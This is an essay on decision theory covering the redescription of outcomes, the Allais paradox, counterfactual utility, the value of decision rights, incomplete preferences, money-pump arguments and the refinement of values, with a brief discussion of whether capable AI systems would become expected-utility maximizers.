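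But we could redescribe lotteries too. Independence relates choices involving a sure prize to choices involving a 30% chance of the same prize. Someone who violates it could say that a prize won against the odds is a different prize from one she was certain to get. If every outcome includes the whole gamble it came from and the gambles she turned down for it, no outcome appears in two different choices that she could really face, so those choices can't conflict. The conditions therefore restrict her choices only if some outcomes can appear in more than one of them.

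### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a way to decide which outcomes those are. He imagines Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains.

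Maurice's preferences are circular if there are three outcomes. He can reply that there are four, because staying at home after turning down Rome differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome's rule counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the cowardice of turning down the mountains is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice has four outcomes and no cycle. If it isn't, he has three outcomes, and his preferences are irrational.

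The cake-eating guest passes this test, given how most people view manners, but the twitching creature presumably doesn't. If nothing could justify preferring a twitch at noon to a twitch a second later, the two histories count as the same outcome, and the creature has to be indifferent between them.

One objection to Broome's rule is that somebody has to judge what could justify a preference, so we can't check whether someone's preferences are transitive until we have decided which things are worth caring about. The VNM conditions had seemed neutral about what people should want, since a saint and a torturer could both meet them. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right, any difference between outcomes can justify a preference, and the rule doesn't exclude any of them.

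Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against those followers of Hume who think reason demands only consistency. He argues that reason can't demand even consistency unless it also demands something more. Sen's claim that we have to look beyond choices to values or norms leads to a similar conclusion.

The philosopher James Dreier more modestly suggests asking people which differences they had in mind. If Maurice says he wasn't thinking about cowardice and sees no difference between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences are inconsistent by his own account. Dreier's method requires no judgement about what Maurice should care about, but it depends on his honesty, and someone determined to look consistent could claim to care about anything. Which approach is better seems to depend on the purpose. We should use Maurice's own distinctions, however silly, to describe what he values,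 but we need something like Broome's rule to criticize him as irrational when he insists on a silly one.

### Whether redescription explains anything

*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) argues that limits on redescription leave another problem unsolved. It discusses the Allais choices, a pair of choices between gambles that many people make and that conflict with independence. A common defence of these choices is that someone who gives up a sure sum for a gamble and wins nothing gets "nothing, with regret". This outcome differs from getting nothing when no sure sum was on offer, so the choices no longer conflict with independence.

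Mongin and Baccelli reply that removing a contradiction isn't an explanation. Once the outcomes are relabeled, expected utility theory allows the choices that people make, but it equally allows the opposite ones. Likewise, if "won in a fair toss" is a separate outcome, the theory allows the mother to prefer either the toss or handing over the treat.

This seems a little harsh, because the theory never tells us what someone prefers until we know her utilities. A new label can explain something if it also helps with the next case, but not if we use it only once to remove a contradiction. The penalty of 5 for taking the largest slice implies that if the host adds a giant slice, the guest will switch to the large one. The value of a fair toss explained why the mother refused to toss again.

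Mongin and Baccelli also complain that the defence adds feelings to the outcomes only where this is convenient. In a gamble that can pay 500, 100 or nothing, someone who gets 100 may be disappointed that it wasn't 500, but defenders tend to mention only the disappointment of getting nothing. Mongin and Baccelli find it more natural to leave the outcomes alone and let the feelings affect how people evaluate them, as theories of regret and disappointment do by changing the utility function or the way it combines with probabilities. They regard including as much as possible in the outcomes as a method, which we should judge by how fruitful it is.

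Mongin and Baccelli's remaining objection uses lotteries within lotteries. A ticket usually pays a large prize but sometimes pays nothing. In one game, a player who doesn't draw the ticket gets a good sum for certain, and in another she gets nothing. If she draws the ticket in both games and it pays nothing both times, they see no reason for her to feel worse in one game than in the other, because what she would have got without the ticket no longer matters. But the defence works only if she feels worse in the game with the sure sum. By the reduction condition, that game is equivalent to a single gamble in which getting nothing comes with regret, so she must feel regret in the two-stage version too. Denying this means giving up reduction, which is part of the theory the defence was supposed to save.

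The argument is persuasive about disappointment, though some people might keep thinking about the sure sum. It doesn't apply to the mother, because she refuses Benjamin a second toss precisely because of what could have happened earlier, and that reason has nothing to do with how anyone feels.

### Duties as rankings

Some philosophers have tried to treat moral duties the way we treated politeness. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we can rank futures lower when the agent breaks a promise in them, and her duty is then to bring about the best future open to her. They call this consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If it always worked, every moral theory would be a form of consequentialism.

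Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories can't be recast as maximizing the good. He breaks the idea of maximizing the good into three conditions and finds moral theories that violate each. One condition is that the ranking of futures must be the same for everyone. Suppose Ada should keep her promise even if this leads Ben and Carla to break theirs, and Ben should keep his even if this leads Ada and Carla to break theirs. If we describe futures only by who breaks a promise, a shared ranking must put the future in which only Ada does so below the one in which Ben and Carla do, and the one in which only Ben does so below the one in which Ada and Carla do. If an extra broken promise always makes a future worse, the ranking is circular: Ada alone is worse than Ben and Carla, who are worse than Ben alone, who is worse than Ada and Carla, who are worse than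 Ada alone.

Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. Some people think that someone faces a dilemma if she has made two promises and can keep only one. A maximizing theory meets this condition when there are only a few options, because at least one of them ranks highest and is therefore right. Brown's remaining condition, dominance, requires roughly that a theory's verdicts in different choices be consistent with a single ranking.

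A VNM ranking belongs to one agent, so it avoids the first difficulty. Ada can rank futures in which she breaks her promise below futures in which other people break theirs. But the difficulty returns when her own promises conflict over time. If each broken promise has a utility of −10 and breaking one today would prevent her from breaking two next week, she should break it. Someone who thinks she should still keep it has to count today's promise for more than twice as much as each of next week's. When next week comes, that week's promises will have to count for more. Her ranking then changes over time, so no single ranking of complete futures describes her duty.

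Uncertainty makes absolute duties harder still to represent. Suppose Ada thinks that no benefit could ever justify breaking a promise. She prefers keeping her promise and gaining something to only keeping it, and she prefers only keeping it to breaking it. Continuity then requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes that she finds exactly as good as the middle one, so she must accept some risk of breaking the promise for the sake of the gain. If she accepts none, no VNM utility function represents her preferences. She would also find ordinary activities hard to justify, since almost anything she does slightly raises the chance that she will forget her promise or be late. Most people who take promises seriously do accept such small risks, so a large finite penalty may describe their preferences better than an absolute prohibition.

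### What would have happened

A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let him die on the standard one. Whether the new drug killed him depends on whether he would have lived without it, and two futures with exactly the same events could differ on that. A ranking can therefore reflect the doctor's view only if complete futures include facts about what would have happened otherwise.

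Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study utility functions of this kind. An outcome in their enlarged space lists the decision, its result, and what would have resulted from each alternative. They point out that the VNM theorem applies to this space as it does to any other set of outcomes, so someone who maximizes expected utility on it meets all the theorem's conditions.

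The same preferences can violate the conditions when applied to ordinary outcomes. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes.

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

Suppose someone cares only about getting more than the lottery she turned down would have given her, and the draws are independent. A beats B in 5 of the 9 possible pairs of prizes, B beats C in 5 of 9, and C beats A in 5 of 9, so she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices are circular if we treat them as preferences among three lotteries.

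In the enlarged space, "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different items. The first has expected utility 5/9 and the second 4/9. Of the six such items, three tie at the top and three at the bottom, so there is no cycle. Building on earlier work on regret, Koch and colleagues also show when we can be sure that such cycles won't arise on ordinary outcomes. The part of the utility that concerns the unchosen option has to be the same whichever option she picks, so that it cancels out of the comparison.

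Independence can fail too. In another of their examples, the options are a prize for certain, a 50% chance of it and a 25% chance of it. The agent values the sure prize more the less likely the 25% ticket is to win. Here the sure prize is worth 3/4 to her, the 50% ticket 1/2 and the 25% ticket 5/8. The 50% ticket is the same as a one-third chance of the sure prize and a two-thirds chance of the 25% ticket. Since she prefers the sure prize to the 25% ticket, independence requires her to prefer this mixture to the 25% ticket, but she doesn't.

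Such preferences can look absurd. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined someone who has to play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun. The seven-chamber gun is safer. But suppose surviving only because of choosing the six-chamber gun has utility 1, and surviving only because of choosing the seven-chamber gun has utility 1/2. If the guns are independent, the first outcome has probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, which adds 5/42 to the expected utility of choosing the six-chamber gun. The second has probability 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which adds only 3/42 to that of choosing the seven-chamber gun. The more dangerous gun therefore has the higher expected utility.

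Koch and colleagues answer with a bail example that uses the same numbers. If a judge releases people before trial, 5/6 of them avoid a new arrest. If the judge demands cash bail, 6/7 do. Assuming independence again, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad for the state to cause harm as to fail to prevent it should release them. The same reasoning is absurd for the guns but defensible for bail, so the form of the utility function isn't at fault.

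This seems right, but for this consistency the theorem requires preferences over all lotteries on the enlarged outcomes, including policies that treat each person according to what would have happened to him either way. No judge could follow such a policy. Nobody can observe how many people bail harms, either, because each person either gets bail or doesn't. Koch and colleagues note that we can always calculate expected utility from ordinary data only if the actual and alternative results enter the utility function as separate terms in a sum. The bail example doesn't meet this condition, because whether bail harmed someone depends on both results together.

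### Paying to keep a decision

On the view that terminal value belongs to complete futures, an unused option has value only through what it might lead to. But someone could also value having options, or making her own decisions, for its own sake. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe two extreme ways to value a set of options. One counts only the best option, as an agent who cares only about results would. The other assigns value to having all the equally good alternatives. Their own measure lies between the two and uses an adjustable function to set how much weight the less valued options get.

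Counting options is not an adequate measure of freedom, because ten walking routes to work arguably offer less freedom than one walking route and one cycling route. Fayard and colleagues also assume that an option adds nothing if another is at least as good in every respect, so someone who can walk to work gains no freedom from being able to hop there on one leg. A ranking of futures can reflect these judgments if the description of each future includes what the person could have done.

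Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested whether people value decisions in this way in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). In a series of games, one participant, the principal, could keep a decision or hand it to another, the agent. Whoever made the decision chose between two projects, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and paid for effort that made the project more likely to succeed. The principal chose a project and an effort level to use if she kept control, and named the minimum effort from the agent at which she would give up control. If the agent's effort met that minimum, the agent's choices took effect. Otherwise, the principal's did.

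Suppose, with invented numbers, that a principal would choose a 60% chance of success for herself and would hand over the decision only if the agent's effort made success at least 75% likely. At 75%, she is indifferent between deciding and letting the agent decide. Each option is a gamble with known payoffs for both people. Later in the experiment, the principals put a cash value on these gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision for anyone to make. If they had cared only about the payoffs, they would have valued the two gambles equally.

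On average, the gamble that came from handing over the decision was worth 16.7% more than the one that came from keeping it. The principals had therefore given up money to stay in control. Dislike of risk or concern for the other person's earnings can't easily explain this, since both would have affected the value of the plain lotteries too. A weakness of the method is that it compares a threshold with a price, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets showed that two ways of asking about the same gamble can produce very different answers.

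*The Control Premium* (2014), by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, supports the same conclusion with a different experimental design. Participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about their own and their partner's chances, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximize their expected winnings. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

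These choices don't conflict with expected utility theory if the outcome includes who decided. But the participants may have wanted something other than to decide for themselves. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel ran an experiment to separate a liking for freedom, a liking for power and a dislike of interference by others, and found that the dislike of interference explained more than either of the other two. If that holds generally, many people who pay to keep a decision would be nearly as happy to leave it to a coin toss, because no other person would be making it for them.

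## Whether a rational agent needs a complete ranking

Tossing a coin makes sense when two options are equally good, but people also do it when they can't say which is better. The VNM theorem's completeness condition rules out the second situation. Without this condition, no single utility function fits a person's preferences. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called this condition "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from that passage.

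### A raise that settles nothing

Irene has two job offers, one from a law firm and one from an orchestra. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither. The law firm then adds £500 a year to its offer. She prefers the new law offer to the old one but still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra's.

If the two original offers had been equally good for her, anything better than the law job would also have been better than the orchestra job, so she would have preferred the law job with the extra £500. She didn't, so the original offers weren't equally good. Neither was better than the other, so her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

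Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts two examples. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding a bill to either pot makes her prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. She may have to take one of them, but she can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. A large enough improvement can still settle such a choice. If the firm offered Irene ten times the salary, she would presumably give up the clarinet.

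The argument assumes that preference and indifference combine as transitivity requires, and for some people they don't. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent in both comparisons. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. Irene's indifference may also fail to be transitive, though she can easily notice a difference of £500. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. It concludes that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally, and that arguably they reveal one only if the preferences are complete after all. This makes sense in Irene's case, because if she has a gap in her preferences,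 she can take either the orchestra job or the better-paid law job, since she prefers nothing to either. If she is indifferent instead, her indifference conflicts with her preference for more money.

### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that the options in cases like Irene's are incomparable, as they seem to be, meaning that neither career is better and they aren't equally good. On his view, it would be irrational for her to choose a worse option, but she is free to choose among the rest.

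Ruth Chang argues that the two jobs are still comparable. If the orchestra job meant playing badly for almost no money, Irene would rank law above it. A series of small improvements in the playing and the pay would turn that job into the real offer. Chang argues that no such improvement could make two comparable things incomparable, so the real offer must also be comparable with law. Since it is neither better, worse nor equally good, she concludes that there must be a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her argument is uncomfortably similar to the argument that removing a single grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

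That resemblance suggests a third explanation, that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that law is better for Irene than the orchestra. Each way of making the term precise would then give a complete ranking, but nothing would make one of them the correct one. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the standard argument against intransitive preferences works if the agent's preferences are merely indeterminate but fails if they can rationally be incomplete.

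Or perhaps Irene has a complete ranking and doesn't know what it is. This explanation is the most convenient for VNM theory, but it doesn't quite fit the example. Suppose she thinks the orchestra will turn out to be worth 40 or 60 to her, with equal probability, and law is worth 50. The averages are equal, so a raise worth even 1 should make her choose law. To explain why the raise doesn't settle it, we have to add that she can't put exact probabilities on her own values, and then her probabilities are incomplete instead of her ranking.

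Ignorance is a better explanation when Irene hasn't yet thought about the options. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. But Irene has already compared the two jobs without arriving at a ranking.

### Experiments that let people decline to rank

People who are forced to choose between two options appear to have a preference even if they can't compare the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) reviews other methods, such as asking people directly whether they can compare two options or testing whether they will pay to postpone the choice.

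Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people about gambles for money and let them report that they couldn't compare two of them. To encourage honest reports, they estimated each person's preferences from her choices and paid her based on the estimate rather than the choices themselves. Of the subjects, 39% reported such incompleteness, though not often, and up to 98% showed indirect signs of it. People were more inconsistent when they were forced to choose. Incompleteness was about as common among people who were certain of their beliefs and in gambles with known probabilities, so most of it seems to come from imprecise tastes rather than doubts about the odds.

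Other experimental designs give roughly similar figures. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) tested a theory on which a person has a range of probabilities in mind and prefers one option to another only if it does better under every one of them. About half the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, and neither mistakes nor the coffee drinker's kind of indifference could explain this. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could choose several items from a menu, knowing that one menu, picked at random, would come back for a final decision. The choices of nearly 60% fitted models with stable preferences that allowed for indifference or gaps.

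These percentages cover different kinds of behaviour, and someone who reports a single gap may have an almost complete ranking. The studies also used small prizes, mostly money. Still, people who can't always rank two gambles for a few pounds probably can't rank every pair of complete futures.

### Several utility functions at once

Incomplete preferences can still be represented with utilities, usually by a set of utility functions. A person prefers one option to another when at least one function in the set ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Aumann had shown that some single function can respect all the preferences such a person has, but that function also ranks options she leaves unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent her preferences exactly, including where they are incomplete, if those preferences meet the other VNM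 conditions, with a suitable form of continuity.

Two functions are enough for Irene. One gives more weight to music and the other to security. We can add a job teaching music in a school.

| Career | Music weighs more | Security weighs more |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 8 |
| Law with the raise | 5 | 9 |
| Orchestra | 8 | 4 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |

The raise improves the law job on both utility functions, so she prefers it to the original offer. The orchestra ranks above both law jobs on one function and below both on the other, so she has no preference between the orchestra and either law job. A raise worth 5 would bring the law job to 9 and 13, and she would choose it over the orchestra.

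Irene need not think of herself as having exactly these two functions. Adding their average to the set changes nothing, because whatever ranks higher on both also ranks higher on the average. The set therefore doesn't list separate points of view in her mind, just as a single VNM function didn't describe a calculation she made.

Irene prefers neither law nor the orchestra to teaching. But a fair coin toss between law and the orchestra has an expected utility of 6 on both of her utility functions, and teaching has only 5, so she prefers the toss. However the coin lands, she will have a job she doesn't prefer to the one she turned down. This violates a principle called Negative Dominance, which requires that a person who prefers one gamble to another also prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that people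 whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this principle and independence. Preferences represented by a set of utility functions, like Irene's, satisfy independence. Someone who finds her preference for the toss absurd has a reason to reject either independence or incompleteness, but the result doesn't determine which.

### Useful whatever the end

Instrumental value is the difference a thing makes to expected utility. If an agent has two utility functions, a thing makes two such differences, and they can have the same sign even when the agent does not rank the ends.

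When Irene was a student, she had a 50% chance of getting into whichever career she tried for, and failure was worth 0 on both functions. A scholarship would have raised that chance to 80%.

| Plan | Music weighs more | Security weighs more |
|---|---|---|
| Try for law | 2 | 4 |
| Try for law with the scholarship | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Try for the orchestra | 4 | 2 |
| Try for the orchestra with the scholarship | 6.4 | 3.2 |

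The scholarship helps for both careers and on both utility functions, so it has clear instrumental value even for someone who can't rank the ends it serves. Many things people pursue, such as health, savings and free time, are useful in the same way.

It is less clear how much the scholarship is worth to her. Suppose she is trying for law. If applying for the scholarship lowers her utility by 1 on each function, she still prefers to apply. If it lowers her utility by 2, trying for law with the scholarship comes to 1.2 and 4.4, compared with 2 and 4 without it, and there is again a gap in her preferences. The same problem arises in full for a means that serves only one end. She would have no preference between equally good chances of a legal career and a musical one, and so none between a place at law school and a place at a conservatoire that gave her those chances.

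### Trading down

The main argument that incomplete preferences are irrational is the money pump argument, in which a series of trades leaves the agent with a sure loss. Thornley credits this version of the argument to Chang.

1. Irene holds the law offer with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for the orchestra job. She doesn't prefer the law job, so she may accept.
2. The same person offers to swap the orchestra job for the law job without the raise. She doesn't prefer the orchestra, so she may accept again.
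3. She now has the law job without the raise. She could have kept the raise by doing nothing.

In the table, she goes from 5 and 9 to 8 and 4, and then to 4 and 8, which is worse than her starting point in both columns.

But nothing in her preferences forces her to accept either swap. If she stops after the first one, the trader has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson accepts this and looks for a rule that would keep her from ending up with less. He argues that if she knows the second offer is coming, the first swap is the irrational one. Once she holds the orchestra job, the raise is out of reach, and she can't be irrational for swapping one job for another that she finds no worse. So if she ends up with less, the mistake must have been the first swap. He adds that whether a swap is rational can't depend on what she does later. She should therefore never give up an option for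 a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't get her anything she prefers.

He then uses that cautious rule against her. She again starts with the law offer and the raise, and knows that up to four offers will come.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with the raise, less £100 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law with the raise, less £200 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | The orchestra job | Offer 4 |
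| 4 | The orchestra job at slightly lower pay | Law with the full raise |

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the worse-paid orchestra job and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the well-paid one, so she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between law less £200 and the well-paid orchestra job, and again she might accept or refuse. Accepting offer 1 costs her £100, while refusing it could cost her £200 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers. So she pays £100, although she could have kept the full raise by refusing all four offers.

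### Remembering what was passed up

As a simple defence, Thornley proposes that Irene never choose an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. In the two-swap pump, she can take the orchestra job but then won't go back to law without the raise. When she faces the four offers, she can refuse the first three. At the fourth, this policy rules out the worse-paid orchestra job because she has already turned down the better-paid one, so she keeps the law job and the raise.

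The policy also never makes her act against a preference. It could do so only if it ruled out an option for being worse than the raise she had given up, and left her only with options worse than that one. By transitivity, every remaining option would then be worse than the raise, and she would have foreseen this and kept the raise.

Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan and objects to each. Following a plan against one's present preferences is irrational. Someone who changes her preferences to suit the plan concedes that the old ones were faulty. The mildest version, on which a person keeps to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it, is close to Thornley's policy. Gustafsson grants that it would block the four-offer pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality can. By the fourth offer, the well-paid orchestra job is gone, and the fact that she once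 could have had it is a sunk cost, so she has no more reason than before to turn down the worse-paid one.

This is a good argument that she wouldn't be irrational to take the worse-paid job, but a weaker argument that she has to pay £100 to avoid the choice. If Irene knows she always keeps to her policy, refusing the first offer carries no risk, and under the cautious rule she pays for protection against something she is certain she won't do. Gustafsson answers that his derivation of the rule doesn't mention her beliefs about her future choices, so it holds even when she is certain, but that seems more like a reason to doubt the derivation.

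Thornley's policy works only if Irene remembers which options she has turned down. Gustafsson thinks only the options she can still reach should matter, so an agent with no memory would choose as well as any other. They mostly agree about foresight, since both assume that she knows every offer in advance and can reason backwards from the last. Without that knowledge, she might find that every remaining option is worse than something she gave up, and the policy would then rule them all out. Thornley says such a loss shows only that she was ignorant, not that her preferences were defective.

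His policy also needs strict preferences to be transitive, which we can't assume of people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which completeness and transitivity failed together, whereas most theories give up one and keep the other. If someone had gaps in their preferences and also preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy could exclude all three. But Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, so if the money pump for completeness fails, he can't use that argument as it stands.

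### When a loss is only hypothetical

Gustafsson thinks the likelihood of meeting such a trader doesn't matter, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck. On his view, preferences that would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks the more practical question of whether we should expect highly capable AI systems to behave as expected utility maximizers. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, but he doubts that such systems would remove every weakness of this kind.

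A weakness in an agent's preferences does no harm until somebody exploits it, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the right goods. Most real exploitation works through lies, threats or better information, and a complete ranking doesn't protect against those. Making preferences consistent takes effort and computation that the agent could use for something else, such as understanding the stock market. Bales also points out that company boards decide by majority vote. A board of three can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each member's ranking is transitive, yet companies run this way survive fierce competition.

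Much of this applies to Irene. Nobody is going to offer her a cycle of career trades, and weeks more of agonizing over law and music would be worse for her than going without the £500. This makes it hard to argue that people need complete rankings to avoid doing badly, though the gap in her ranking may still be irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

### Where reflection might lead

A defender of complete rankings might accept all this and still say that gaps show unfinished thinking. Whether that is true of Irene depends on which of the four explanations of her case is right. If she doesn't know her own ranking, reflection could reveal it. If her preferences are vague, she could make them precise in several ways, none more correct than the others. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, she could reflect perfectly and still have a gap in her ranking.

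*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether every mind becomes an expected utility maximizer as it gets smarter or whether this is only one of several stable forms, and leans towards the second view. People who believe that they ought to maximize expected utility may get better at it, which looks like convergence but is partly imitation, and people with another ideal might get better at that. The post's "maybe-example" of another form is an economy, which gains power over time but has no fixed utility function because influence keeps moving between people with different goals. It is doubtful, though, whether an economy counts as a mind.

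In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he has seen no good argument that reflection would make an agent's care about the far future crowd out its care about how it acts, for example about being honest. Some people think this would happen even if the care about the future were much weaker at first. But an agent that cares about honesty would judge a plan to stop caring about it by its present values, and would rate the plan poorly. So care about conduct can survive reflection for the same reason that care about the future can.

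Byrnes does see one pressure in the other direction, because agents that care only about the far future will, other things being equal, have more effect on it than agents that also care about behaving well. That affects who wins a competition, but it gives an honest person no reason to want to change. The post also gives a reason to doubt that such agents would have more effect. An agent interested only in one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because it wouldn't have to supervise them so closely.

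Another participant, habryka, replied that the exploitation arguments are a good reason to meet the VNM conditions. He said he wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back unless he really liked riding in taxis. Byrnes answered that someone who cares about what she does along the way, as well as the outcome, can admit that her behaviour looks exploitable and still want to behave that way.

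Caring about conduct is compatible with ranking complete futures, since these can include whether Irene acts honestly. But it is a reason not to expect reflective people to rank futures only by how they end. If Irene cares about both honesty and the far future, and neither concern displaces the other, she still has to weigh them, and Byrnes's argument doesn't guarantee that she will find one correct way to trade them off.

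One commenter thought that until we see the options, we often can't know how much of one quality we would give up for another. A designer wants a vase to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but she can't say how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has several good vases in front of her, so designing the vase is partly an experiment to find out what she wants.

### Refining one's own values

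In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model something similar mathematically, using Jeffrey's framework. An agent takes an option she has considered only in general terms and divides it into more specific versions. She doesn't know how she will value them, but on average she expects the option to turn out as good as she now thinks it is. London and Mohseni prove that dividing her best option has a positive expected benefit if she considers it possible that the versions differ in value.

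Suppose Irene values law and the orchestra at 50 each on a single scale. She then considers two kinds of law that she would be equally likely to practise, and expects to value one at 60 and the other at 40. The average is still 50, but she can now choose the better kind, so she gains 10. If drawing each distinction takes effort, she should continue until the next one is expected to add less value than the effort takes away. If successive distinctions have expected gains of 10, 4 and 1, and the effort takes away 3 each time, she should draw the first two, for a net gain of 8.

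The model also covers people who can't weigh their values against each other. On the two functions described earlier, law is worth 4 and 8 and the orchestra 8 and 4. Irene might discover that "law" covers both a commercial firm, worth −1 and 7, and part-time work for a musicians' union that leaves her time to play, worth 9 and 9. The averages are still 4 and 8, but the union job beats the orchestra on both functions, so she can take it without deciding how to weigh security against music. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability as long as she hasn't ruled it out in advance. They don't claim that it is likely, and it helps her only if she can choose which kind of law she practises.

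The result is a good reason to reflect, but it doesn't follow that reflection ends in a single ranking. The one-scale part of the model assumes there is a ranking to approach, because it starts from an ideal agent who has already evaluated every possible distinction. In the two-scale part, the union job makes the old comparison unnecessary but doesn't settle it. If the union withdrew its offer and the commercial firm turned out to be worth 4 and 8 after all, Irene would still have no preference between the firm and the orchestra.

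*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose every time with people who could put a choice off. Most of those who put choices off departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, not by choosing inconsistently, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than standard rational choice did. People who had to choose were less consistent, but the difference seemed to shrink during the experiment, although they received no new information. They may have been discovering what they already preferred, or they may just as easily have settled on an answer and stuck to it, since their choices would look the same in both cases.

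## Whether a gamble is worth only the average of its branches

Suppose Irene eventually ranks the orchestra first, teaching second and law third. Her ranking doesn't determine her preferences between gambles on these careers, such as whether she would give up a guaranteed teaching job for an even chance of the orchestra or law. Two people with the same ranking could reasonably choose differently.

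A ranking of futures alone gives no reason to value a gamble at the average of its branches. The VNM theorem also assumes continuity and independence, which together imply that each branch adds its utility times its probability to the gamble's total, whatever the other branches contain.

### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the idea in 1953 with a pair of choices. In each, a ticket drawn at random from those numbered 1 to 100 determines the prize. The table shows the prizes in millions of dollars.

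| Gamble | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have had $1 million for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C because they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better to them than an 11% chance of $1 million.

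Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the three prizes. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = u(1) − [0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)] = 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0)

EU(C) − EU(D) = [0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)] − [0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0)] = 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0).

The two differences are equal. Preferring A to B requires this number to be positive, and preferring D to C requires it to be negative, so no utility function over money fits both choices.

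Economists usually explain caution with Bernoulli's point that extra money matters less to richer people. Someone might prefer £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000 because £1,000 is worth only four times as much to her as £100. If £100 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.8. But this can't explain Allais's choices, because the algebra holds however quickly the value of extra money falls.

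Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was arguing about how a rational person may choose, as well as how people do choose. Leonard Savage's own theory forbids the pattern, but he chose that way himself when he first saw the problem. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then convinced himself that he had made an error. He had laid the gambles out by ticket number, as in the table. A and B have the same prize in the last column, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the two choices look identical, so Savage kept his first choice and changed his second.

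### Only one branch will happen

Savage's reasoning rests on a simple argument for independence, which the economist Paul Samuelson also gave in the early 1950s. Goods that a person has together can affect each other's value. A left glove is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But a coin toss between the two gloves gives her only one, so the glove she didn't win can't add to the value of the one she did. Likewise, if ticket 11 comes up, tickets 12–100 didn't, and what they would have paid seems irrelevant to how bad it is to get nothing.

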